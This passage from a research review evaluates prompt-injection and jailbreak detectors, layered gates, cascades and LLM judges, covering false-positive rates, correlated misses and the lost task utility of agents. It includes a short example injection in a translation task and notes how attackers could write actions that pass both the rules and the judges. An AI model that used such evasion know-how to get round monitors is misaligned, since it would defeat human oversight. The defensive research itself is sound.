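- **Harmful requests** paired 384 of these with 384 ordinary instructions, so this test concerns a different problem from injection.
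- **Hard negatives** paired 339 injections with the 339 harmless prompts in NotInject.
- **Standard injections** had 1,993 attacks and as many harmless prompts from the security company Qualifire.

The table gives average recall at an FPR of 1%. RoBERTa is a trained neural classifier similar to DeBERTa. The structural signals are the components of the rule-based score described earlier, such as attempts to override instructions.

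| Detector | Familiar | Harmful requests | Hard negatives | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| Word weights, keyword flags and structural signals | 29.2% | 8.9% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Embedding classifier | 50.8% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Embedding classifier, uncertain cases rescored | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| RoBERTa | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
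| RoBERTa and structural signals | 56.3% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| DeBERTa | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |

No detector led in all four tests. DeBERTa had the highest recall on familiar prompts and hard negatives, and RoBERTa with structural signals led on harmful requests. ProtectAI v2, which the researchers ran without retraining, did better on standard injections than the other detectors they chose for comparison. At a false-positive rate of 5%, its recall on standard injections was 33.3%, compared with 30.5% for RoBERTa with structural signals. Its recall on the hard negatives was 0.3% at the same false-positive rate.

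Which detector performs best also depends on the measure. By macro-F1, the word-weight classifier scored highest on hard negatives and DeBERTa on harmful requests. An embedding classifier with a structural adjustment scored highest on standard injections, but it caught only 6.3% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

Adding structural signals to RoBERTa raised its score by one or two points in three of the tests and by almost 17 points on the hard negatives. The true gain on the hard negatives could be much smaller, because RoBERTa's recall there without the added signals had a standard deviation of 11 points across only three training runs.

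That gain came only at low FPRs. The structural signals raised recall on the hard negatives from 34.8% to 44.5% at an FPR of 5%, but lowered it from 56.9% to 53.2% at 10%. The AUC also fell, from 0.834 to 0.762, so a developer who chose by AUC would have rejected the blend, even though it did better at the FPRs a gate is likely to use.

The blend needed the separate structural signals to achieve this. When Akinrele and Gowda gave the final model the total structural score instead of the separate signals, recall on the hard negatives was 10.1%, slightly below RoBERTa alone. The total adds up the signals with fixed weights, so it doesn't show which of them produced a high score. With the separate signals, the final model can give more weight to those that distinguish attacks in its training data.

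Adding signals to the word-weighting classifier did much more harm, cutting its recall on the hard negatives from 23.2% to 1.2%. The keyword flags alone lowered it to 1.1%. These flags respond to the kind of wording found in NotInject's harmless prompts. On familiar prompts, the same additions raised recall slightly. The classifier probably learned from its training data to rely on the flags, and that data contained nothing like NotInject to correct this.

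Handling uncertain prompts separately also worked badly at 1% FPR. In one version, the embedding classifier decided clear cases alone, and a small trained model rescored the uncertain ones using several signals. On familiar prompts, macro-F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.862, but recall at 1% FPR fell from 50.8% to 10.5%. Another version sent uncertain prompts to a fallback model, and its recall at 1% FPR was zero in every test.

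The likely cause is that the two models' scores are on different scales. A harmless prompt that the embedding classifier scores as uncertain can get a very high score from the fallback model and end up above most of the clear attacks. A few such prompts are enough to reach a 1% false-alarm limit. The results show that replacing some of a detector's scores with another model's can ruin its ranking at low false-alarm rates. Routing might still work if the gate used separate thresholds for clear and uncertain cases.

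### Measuring the contribution of one layer

Researchers usually judge which part of a combined gate is responsible for its good results by switching a part off and counting the detections lost. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* that this method can give the wrong answer.

BARBICAN, a gateway tested by the research group that built it, screens calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. It first applies pattern rules and compares inputs with known kinds of attack. Inputs with an uncertain score go to an arbitrator, a small DeBERTa classifier. If the gateway can't resolve a case, it blocks the input.

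The test had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The gateway caught 80.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the benign prompts. It sent 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator, and 96.8% of these were attacks.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş left the arbitrator in place and replaced its verdict with a constant, either always "attack" or always "harmless", because switching it off would also have left it unclear what happens to the prompts it would have judged. The rest of the gateway worked as before, so any difference came from the verdicts alone. They also fixed a fault in how the arbitrator split text into tokens, and in another run replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2.

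| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.67% | 4.16% |
| Switched off, with its prompts passed on as allowed | 674 | 75.29% | 4.15% |
| Always "attack" | 12 | 80.77% | 4.16% |
| Always "harmless" | 140 | 79.55% | 4.16% |
| Fault repaired | 55 | 80.34% | 4.16% |
| Replaced by Prompt Guard 2 | 16 | 80.74% | 4.16% |

In an ordinary removal test, taking out the arbitrator would lower recall by more than five points. Most of that drop would occur because the gateway then treats the arbitrator's prompts as allowed, so the rule that blocks unresolved cases no longer applies to them. When the researchers switched off the arbitrator but kept its prompts unresolved, only 135 decisions changed.

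A constant "attack" verdict caught 12 more attacks than the arbitrator did. Under the gateway's other rules, a "harmless" verdict could release only 152 of the 7,453 prompts. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect arbitrator would only have matched the constant verdict.

This explains why better classifiers made so little difference. The repair raised the arbitrator's AUC from 0.392 (worse than chance) to 0.855. Recall still fell slightly because the repaired arbitrator labeled more prompts harmless, and the only prompts those labels could release were attacks. Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified 202 of the uncertain prompts as harmless, but the gateway still blocked all of them.

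The same fault had a much larger effect in an earlier version of BARBICAN, where a "harmless" verdict could release 3,309 harmless prompts. When the fault first appeared there, the FPR rose from 43.2% to 64.5%, and recall rose from 90.8% to 97.8%. A stage's contribution therefore depends on which decisions it can change as well as on its accuracy.

Prompt Guard 2 had more effect in an earlier stage, where its score helped decide which prompts were uncertain. Recall rose to 81.3% and the FPR fell to 3.7%, so the change was an improvement regardless of whether missed attacks or false alarms matter more.

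Two other parts of BARBICAN illustrate why both rates are needed:

- Removing a memory of known attack patterns lowered recall from 80.7% to 78.6%, but it also lowered the FPR from 4.2% to 2.5%. With 1,000 harmless inputs per attack, the memory is worth having only if a missed attack costs more than about 800 false alarms.
- Removing five handwritten rules lowered recall to 73.2% and left the FPR almost unchanged, at 4.0%. This looks like an excellent trade, but the researchers had written the rules for patterns that their own prompt generator produces. That generator supplied 82% of the test prompts.

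The whole gateway performed very differently on data from other sources. On 900 attacks and 1,103 harmless texts that were not in the main test, BARBICAN had a recall of 31.2% and an FPR of 18.0%. Prompt Guard 2 alone had a recall of 78.2% and an FPR of 16.9%. Putting Prompt Guard 2 into the gateway's earlier stage raised the gateway's recall only to 45.4%, at an FPR of 17.1%. Prompt Guard 2 alone therefore caught far more attacks than either version of the gateway at nearly the same FPR.

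The results also depend on what counts as a block. BARBICAN can allow a request, block it, or allow it with limits. The main results count a limited request as allowed because it still runs. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recorded each stage's outcome for every prompt, which let them recalculate the results with limited requests counted as blocked. Nearly all of the arbitrator's effect then disappeared, while the figures for other parts changed by at most 42 decisions. A removal test is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how it counts limited requests.

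Few papers provide enough detail to check for these problems. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences and found that 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating parts to measure their contribution. No evaluation used a constant verdict or reported the share of attacks among the inputs that reached a later stage.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a second detector only when the first one's score is inconclusive. The first detector blocks inputs that score above a high threshold, allows those that score below a low one, and sends the rest to the second. This takes less compute than an OR rule, which has to run every detector before it can allow an input. But the second detector can't catch an attack that the first has already allowed.

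To test this outside BARBICAN, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built a cascade from the stored scores of two public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 came first, and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 classified only the uncertain cases, which were 3,541 of the 25,000 prompts (14%). A third threshold on Prompt Guard 2's score, between the other two, limited which of these prompts Llama Guard 3 could release with a "harmless" verdict.

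Some of the paper's runs switch off the second detector or replace it with a constant. Under the cascade's rules, each of these runs is the same as using Prompt Guard 2 alone at one of its three thresholds. The runs give three points on Prompt Guard 2's ROC curve, which can be compared with the cascade's result, though the paper doesn't make this comparison.

| Gate | FPR, main test | Recall, main test | FPR, other sources | Recall, other sources |
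|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 alone, high threshold | 6.1% | 78.7% | 16.9% | 78.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone, middle threshold | 11.1% | 86.0% | 28.3% | 90.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone, low threshold | 20.9% | 92.2% | 38.2% | 97.2% |
| Cascade | 11.9% | 91.0% | 32.4% | 93.8% |

On the main test, the cascade caught 91.0% of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 alone would catch roughly 87% at the same FPR, estimated from its results at FPRs on either side, so the second detector added about four percentage points of recall. Even a perfect second detector would have raised recall only to 92.2%, at an FPR of 11.1%, because the first detector decided every case it did not pass on.

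The cascade's advantage nearly disappears on texts from other sources. It catches 93.8% of attacks there, and Prompt Guard 2 alone would catch about 93% at the same FPR, a difference too small to distinguish from interpolation error. Llama Guard 3 separated the uncertain cases well on the main test (AUC 0.913), but did little better than chance on those in the new texts (AUC 0.560). The FPRs are also much higher on the new texts because the researchers chose the thresholds using their own synthetic prompts.

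The order of the detectors also matters. The cascade did better on the main test with ProtectAI v2 first instead of Prompt Guard 2, reaching 94.5% recall at a 9.6% FPR. On texts from other sources, its recall was only 63.4%, at a 14.3% FPR. The first detector influences the result most, so its errors on unfamiliar text also affect the result most.

A second detector can add little if nearly all the uncertain inputs are attacks. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş varied which 3,000 prompts counted as uncertain. When at least 97% of them were attacks, no second detector could have corrected more than 80 decisions. Llama Guard 3 at its usual threshold did worse than giving every prompt the same verdict once the share of attacks passed a point between 74% and 88%, depending on which prompts the cascade could release. Choosing a new threshold for the uncertain cases removed the loss. A developer should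 therefore tune the second detector on the inputs that reach it.

SafeHarness, another layered defence, combines a cascade with an OR rule. It runs a language model only when a pattern rule has matched, and raises an alarm if either the rule or the model flags the input. The model therefore cannot affect the alarm, because the pattern rule has already raised it for every input the model checks. The model may still help in other ways, because it rewrites the text that the agent receives. The OR rule could increase recall only if the model also checked texts that the patterns had missed.

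### Does this evidence favour OR over soft blending?

None of these studies compares an OR rule with a soft blend of the same detectors at the same FPR, so there is no direct evidence for preferring either. The argument for OR is therefore theoretical, based on attacks that raise only one signal.

The indirect evidence on blending is mixed. The strongest evidence for it is that RoBERTa with structural signals had higher recall than RoBERTa alone in all four tests at a 1% FPR. BARBICAN also blends seven signals in one stage, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe the result as the most discriminating single score in the gateway. The strongest evidence against blending is that the word-weighting classifier lost nearly all its recall on hard negatives when given more signals. That loss fits the concern that fitted weights fail when the data change.

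However, the same signals might have caused problems in an OR rule. Harmless prompts in NotInject would trigger many of the keyword flags, and a yes-or-no flag has no threshold to raise, so the developer might have had to drop the flags to keep the FPR at 1%. *WAInjectBench* shows a similar problem, since two of its five detectors, DataSentinel and known-answer detection, added more false alarms than detections to the OR rule.

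The missing comparison would require little new work. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş have published the scores that four public classifiers gave to each of their prompts. Another researcher could use some of these scores to set the OR thresholds and fit the weights of a blend, then compare recall on the rest at the same total FPR. The comparison should also include attacks from sources not used in the fitting, because fitted weights are most likely to fail on those, and more harmless text from other sources. An FPR of 1% on the 1,103 harmless texts in the existing set is only 11 false alarms. With 3,000 texts it would be 30, and the uncertainty range would narrow to between about 0.7% and 1.4%.

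## Do the detectors in a stack fail independently?

The joint miss rate of a stack is the share of attacks that every detector misses, which is also the share that get past an OR rule. Developers often estimate it by multiplying the separate miss rates, which gives 1% for two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks. That is correct only if the detectors fail independently. If the second detector misses half of the attacks that the first one missed, the joint miss rate is 5%.

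Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. For detectors with miss rates m₁ and m₂,

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the detectors are independent. With two miss rates of 10%, every 0.1 of correlation adds 0.9 percentage points, so a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the joint miss rate, from 1% to 3.25%.

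### Why separately built detectors miss the same attacks

Two detectors can miss the same attacks even if their developers shared no code or data, because some attacks are hard for both. Suppose each detector misses 5% of easy attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 55% of hard ones. Each then misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, they jointly miss 0.25% of the easy attacks and 30.25% of the hard ones, or 3.25% of all attacks.

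In general, if two detectors have the same chance of missing any given attack, and that chance varies from attack to attack, their joint miss rate is the variance of that chance plus the square of its average. Here that is 2.25% + 1%, or 3.25%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) traces the argument to a 1985 paper by Eckhardt and Lee on separately written versions of the same program.

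Combining two detectors helps more if they tend to miss different attacks. If each misses 55% of its own separate tenth of the attacks and 5% of the rest, 0.75% of attacks get past both, compared with 1% if the detectors failed independently. This is the statistical reason for combining detectors that measure different signals.

### A rule layer and four judges

Yang measured how often the checks in a stack miss the same action, using 1,119 labelled agent actions such as shell commands. These checks examine what an agent is about to do, not the text it has read, so the results apply to injection detectors only by analogy. The stack had a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language models as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The miss rates come from the 560 actions that should have been blocked.

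The rule layer missed 13.4% of these 560 actions, and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did (7 actions). The Haiku judge also missed 10.5%. If its misses were independent of the Opus judge's, 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 actions), a correlation of about 0.43.

To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

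n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

This is the number of independent detectors, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would miss as much as the real stack does.

| Pair | Geometric mean miss rate | Joint miss rate | Calculation | Equivalent layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 11.9% | 1.25% | −4.38 / −2.13 | 2.06 | 1.72 to 2.48 |
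| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% | 5.18% | −2.96 / −2.25 | 1.32 | 1.16 to 1.49 |

The second judge added about a third of what an independent detector with the same miss rate would have added. On this measure, two independent detectors score 2, and two detectors with equal miss rates that always miss the same cases score 1. The minimum score is higher when the miss rates differ. A 50-pattern blocklist that missed 85.7% of the actions had a minimum of at least 1.83 when paired with any judge, so its scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are weak evidence of independence.

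The other pairs followed the same pattern. When referrals to a person also counted as misses, every pair of judges was worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairing a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with each of the other four gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

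These differences held when the judges' miss rates changed. With referrals counted as catches, Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions in the main test, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat. In that repeat, with referrals again counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

### How independent was the rule layer?

The close match between 1.3% and 1.4% overstates the rule layer's independence, because it depends on pooling three collections of actions. Of the rule layer's 75 misses, 46 were in a collection of 87 cloud and infrastructure actions, where Opus missed only one. In a second collection, of 344 actions, the rule layer and Opus missed the same six actions, about twice as many as independence predicts. Calculating the prediction separately for each collection gives a total of about four shared misses, but there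 were seven.

That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.17). But all four pairs of the rule layer and a judge show a gap in the same direction once the collections are separated, and Yang reports that a planned test failed to establish independence for any of them. Pairs of judges still show a much stronger association within the collections, so there is better evidence that the two kinds of pair differ than that rules and judges are independent.

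The contrast was weaker on data from another research team. On 558 risky command-line snippets, the rule layer missed 431 and the three judges each missed between 336 and 407. Misses were a little less than halfway from complete overlap to independence for pairs that included the rule layer, compared with 11% to 19% of the way for pairs of judges. On this data, difficulty explains most of the misses that the rule layer shared with the judges.

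Independence is also of limited use if a detector misses too much. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the 87 cloud and infrastructure actions, so even if it were fully independent of its partner, it would let through about half of what its partner missed. It missed about 6% in each of the other two collections, but its developers had tuned it on one of them and added rules after seeing its misses on the other.

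None of the attacks in this study were adapted to the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and include text in it to influence the judges. The figures don't measure how the stack would perform against an attacker looking for actions that both kinds of gate miss.

*WAInjectBench* provides enough data to calculate how often some injection detectors miss the same attacks. PromptArmor and Prompt Guard 2 both missed 70.0% of its text attacks, compared with the 65.6% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.34, even though the detectors work in quite different ways.

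### What a detector adds to a stack

A detector's own miss rate poorly predicts how many of a stack's misses it will catch. Yang formed the four possible stacks of three judges and counted how many of each stack's misses an added detector caught. The table adds up the counts for all four stacks, so an action missed by several stacks can be counted more than once. Referrals to a person count as misses.

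| Added detector | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| The rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The 50-pattern blocklist | 85.7% | 9 |

On their own, the rule layer and a fourth judge missed similar shares of actions, but the rule layer caught almost four times as many of the actions that the other judges missed as the fourth judge did. Adding more cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not reduce the stack's misses, because all four judges had already caught every cloud and infrastructure action that the new rules caught.

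The rule layer's lead depends on how referrals are counted. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person, so its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Counting them as catches lowers the rule layer's total to 31 and the fourth judge's to 21. Four added detectors are too few to predict which kind will help another stack, but the cloud rules show that improving a detector on its own does not necessarily improve the gate.

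### Layered safeguards against jailbreaks

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and their results show that a correlation can easily mislead. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, attacking each one separately. For each of 100 harmful requests, they used an automated search to look for wording that would get past the safeguard and obtain a harmful answer. They ran every search three times.

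One safeguard, a trained guard model, stopped nearly everything in this test. For pairs of the other six, the correlation between the requests that got through ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was distinguishable from the average correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, so these results are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

Most of the correlation arose because some requests were more likely than others to get a harmful answer. Adjusting for each request's success rate without a safeguard cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment cut the correlation by only 34%.

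These correlations also don't measure how often two safeguards miss the same prompt, because the search wrote different prompts for each safeguard. Two safeguards may fail on the same request even if each would stop the prompt that beat the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts. Two of them, a filter for improbable wording and a probe of the model's early layers, had a correlation of 1.00 only because neither blocked any prompts, so a correlation means little without checking that the detectors block something.

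Yang gave every judge the same actions, so differences between attack searches can't explain the judges' shared misses. Some actions may simply be hard for every judge. Estimates of how much this contributed to the shared misses ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals, and the remainder doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw. The cause doesn't change the joint miss rate, but it affects the remedy. If the judges share a flaw, a different kind of detector may fix it, but detecting attacks that look harmless to every reader of the text requires other information, such as who sent it.

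### Votes from the layers of one model

Detectors that read different layers of the same language model have a more obvious reason to fail together, because each layer computes its activity from the one before. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, introduce AEGIS, an injection detector that scores the activity at several layers for signs of an instruction. In one version, each layer votes to block if its score exceeds a threshold, and the gate blocks if enough layers agree. If each of L layers has a false-positive rate of at most β, and blocking takes V votes, the paper gives this bound:

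FPR of the gate ≤ exp(−2L(V/L − β)²).

For a fixed V/L above β, the bound falls exponentially as L grows. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent votes is likely to exceed its average. The table shows what happens to a majority vote when the layers are not independent and each has a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Layers | Votes needed | FPR if independent | The paper's bound | FPR if all layers always agree | Highest possible FPR |
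|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 14.6% | 10% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 8.2% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 10% | 17.5% |

If the layers always agree, the FPR stays at 10%, above the bound for five or seven layers. The last column shows the worst case, in which each harmless text gets either no false votes or just enough to block it. Seven layers with a 10% FPR each cast an average of 0.7 false votes per harmless text. Blocking a text takes four votes, so in the worst case 17.5% of harmless texts are blocked, a higher FPR than any single layer has.

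Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may not be independent and that the bound may be too optimistic. They justify assuming independence for layers that aren't next to each other, but AEGIS uses a window of three or seven layers starting halfway through the model, which suggests that these layers are next to each other.

The published results don't test the bound, because AEGIS by default adds up the layers' scores instead of counting votes. The researchers also set its threshold to give an FPR of 5% on separate harmless text, which would keep the FPR roughly steady for any number of layers. Going from three layers to seven raised the FPR in four of six comparisons on two Llama models and lowered it in the other two.

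More layers can still help. On Llama 3.1, with the window starting halfway, using seven layers instead of three cut the misses on one type of attack from 22.3% to 3.9%, but raised the false positive rate from 1.2% to 2.0%. A direct test of the bound would count how many layers vote to block each harmless text and compare those counts with the counts expected if the layers voted independently.

The paper also understates the detector's FPR on its main model, Qwen3-4B. The text gives 0.29%, but the results table gives 0.0290, which is 2.9%. The reported accuracy of about 98.5%, with almost no missed attacks, fits the higher figure.

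### How to measure joint errors

A developer can measure a stack's joint miss rate by running every detector on the same labelled attacks, with the thresholds already fixed on other data. Each detector has to judge every attack, including those that another has already flagged. The developer then counts the attacks that all of them miss, separately for each family of attack. In this invented test, two detectors judge 500 attacks:

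| Attack family | Attacks | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by both | Expected if independent | 95% interval for joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit overrides | 300 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% to 1.3% |
| Requests worded as business | 150 | 30 | 45 | 18 | 9 | 8% to 18% |
| False facts | 50 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 28% to 54% |
| All | 500 | 66 | 79 | 38 | 10 | 6% to 10% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts 10 joint misses, but there are 38. Multiplying within each family and adding the results predicts 24, so differences in difficulty between families account for half of the excess. The overall joint miss rate of 7.6% would be too low for traffic with more false facts, since the detectors jointly miss 40% of those.

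The intervals matter because joint misses are rare in a good stack. A test with 2 joint misses in 200 attacks gives a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Yang found no joint misses by the rule layer and any single judge on the 129 actions in one collection, but the true rate could still be above 2%. The developer should also count results by template, because attacks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

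To choose a third detector, the developer should run each candidate on the 38 attacks that both current detectors missed and count how many it catches. Excellent recall on explicit overrides adds nothing, because the stack already catches them all. The developer should then test the chosen detector on new attacks, since the candidate that scores best on only 38 cases may have done so partly by luck.

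Overlapping false alarms lower the FPR of an OR rule, but they tend to raise the FPR of a majority vote or an AND rule, which block a harmless text only when several detectors flag it. The developer should therefore record which detectors flag each text, harmless ones included, and set the thresholds using the combined FPR.

Even when counts from separate tests are combined correctly, the total can be too low if one safeguard changes what the others read or how the model responds. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. If the refusals had been independent, 81% of the prompts would have been refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The actual share was 60%, because the refusals overlapped. With all seven running together, 83% were refused, including 23 prompts that had led to no refusal with any safeguard alone. Two of the safeguards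 alter the model's instructions or the prompt, so only a test of the whole system could reveal the extra refusals.

Developers who use a hosted model as a judge should also log which version answers each request. In Yang's main test, the provider ran 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus 5 on Opus 4.8 instead, and for 36 of those 50, the logged version name was the only sign of the change. Switching versions can change both a judge's miss rate and which attacks it misses, so developers should repeat the joint count after any change.

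## What does an alarm cost the application, and can doubtful cases be handed on?

How much harm an alarm does depends on what the application does next. A user may never notice if a mail assistant drops a flagged newsletter, but a travel-booking assistant that drops the only list of flights can't make the booking. Both alarms count the same in recall and FPR, so tests of whole applications also count finished tasks.

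*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of task completion alongside the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present.

False alarms lower benign utility. If an agent completes a share U of its tasks without a gate, and the gate stops a share s of all tasks regardless of difficulty, benign utility falls to U × (1 − s). Under attack, even a correct alarm can keep the agent from finishing the user's task, because the same tool output may contain both the injection and the data the user needs.

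### Equal attack success, unequal utility

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) paired each of 40 office tasks from AgentDojo with one attack. An agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna completed every task and resisted every attack without any defence. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the cases so that each attack matched the topic of the user's task, applied only under a stated condition and changed only the content of the agent's actions. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded without a defence.

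| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa detector | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| PromptArmor | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

PromptArmor removes the instructions it detects and passes on the rest of the text, which probably explains much of its advantage over DeBERTa. A classifier that gives one score to a whole text can't identify the part to remove. Instead of detecting injections, CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's actions and checks each tool call against security policies.

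DeBERTa performs about as well as chance. If the agent would otherwise have completed nearly every task, stopping 60% of tasks at random would leave a utility of 40% and an attack success rate of 7%.

The difference in utility is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of 26% to 55% for DeBERTa and 77% to 96% for PromptArmor. The equal attack success rates are less certain, since three successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 20%. Another defence, MELON, let through eight attacks, compared with seven when no defence was used.

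### Security from blocking nearly everything

In *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the application returns a rejection message whenever a detector flags a document. The test uses a small Qwen3 model and covers 13 collections of tasks. For one collection, Qasper, which contains questions about research papers, the utility score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a score of 0.28 doesn't mean that 28% of the answers were right.

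The table shows utility without attacks, and the success rate of attacks that simply state the attacker's request.

| Detector | Utility, Qasper | Attack success, Qasper | Average utility | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 10% | 0.74 | 56% |
| DataSentinel | 0.04 | 2% | 0.55 | 26% |
| Attention Tracker | 0 | 0% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.28 | 10% | 0.66 | 30% |
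| PIGuard | 0.28 | 10% | 0.72 | 27% |

Attention Tracker let almost no attacks succeed because it blocked almost everything. DataSentinel's heaviest losses were on long documents. On Qasper it kept a seventh of the utility, and blocking six papers in seven at random would have cut attack success to about 1.4%, so there is no sign that DataSentinel distinguished attacked papers from clean ones. It did much better on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, where it kept a utility of 0.99 and cut attack success from 86% to 47%.

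Geng and colleagues ran every detector at its default settings, so some of these failures may come from their thresholds. Attention Tracker ranked successful attacks well in Gupta and Tembey's test, and a higher threshold might have preserved more of its utility here.

They don't report utility under attack for detectors because a flagged input gets no answer. A user who needed the answer would count that as a failure. An outsider can also make a document unavailable by adding an obvious injection to it, so the detector flags it.

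### Removing the suspect text

An application can avoid some of this loss by deleting the suspected injection and keeping the rest. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this with a sanitizer, a language model that receives the user's task and a tool output, then rewrites the output without any suspicious instructions. They compared it with an existing detector on agents based on GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
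|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| | Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| | Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench | None | 51.7% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| | Detector | 6.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| | Sanitizer | 59.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% |

On τ-bench, the sanitizer and the detector both stopped every attack, but the agent completed about eleven times as many tasks under attack with the sanitizer as with the detector. The detector's poor result is consistent with Liu's finding that ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs when they were replayed. If this is the same detector, a task that needed two outputs would avoid a false alarm only about 11% of the time.

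The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of removing text. The sanitizer is a large model that sees the user's task, so it may also be better at recognising injections. A cleaner test would use one detector throughout and change only what happens after an alarm.

AgentDojo also understates utility under attack. Some of its injections overwrite information the task requires, such as the amounts on a bill, so no defence could let the agent complete the task. In other cases, the scoring marks a completed task as failed because the agent sent an extra message. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed such faults, the utility of an undefended agent under one attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

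With the sanitizer in place, the agent tended to fail nine tasks even when there was no attack. The researchers attribute seven of these to the agent's own mistakes and two to the sanitizer deleting information the task needed. They also report that the sanitizer raised no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with those two tasks. The sanitizer no longer blocked every attack when the attacks were stronger. When the researchers used deceptive wording and then revised their attacks in response to the defence, 30.0% succeeded on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, compared with 75.5% against PromptArmor.

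### Text that the task needed

Deleting an instruction is harmless if the user wants a summary, but it damages a translation. Suppose a user asks a model to translate product reviews into Spanish, and one review includes an instruction to ignore the others and call the product terrible. The model can obey the instruction, translate it or leave it out. Leaving it out stops the attack, but the user receives an incomplete translation with no warning.

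Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, call these three outcomes executing, processing and ignoring the text. Ordinary tests often can't distinguish the last two. If the task is to list the universities in a document, and the injection contains only an instruction to reply with a certain word, the correct list is the same whether the model processed the injection as data or ignored it, so a utility score based on that list shows no loss.

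Their benchmark uses injections that affect the correct answer. One injection is a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that executes it answers "California", one that processes it as text adds Stanford to the list the task calls for, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The benchmark has 1,168 such cases in counting, extraction, translation and editing tasks.

The table gives results for two defences and one Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Executing and processing can overlap, because a model may both translate a question and answer it.

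| Model | Executed | Processed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |

Attacks succeed nearly equally often against SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, but the two defences differ in how the model treats the injected text. Among the cases where the undefended model obeyed the injection, the model with SecAlign processed the text in 54.0% and ignored it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, it processed the text in 26.8% and ignored it in 60.3%.

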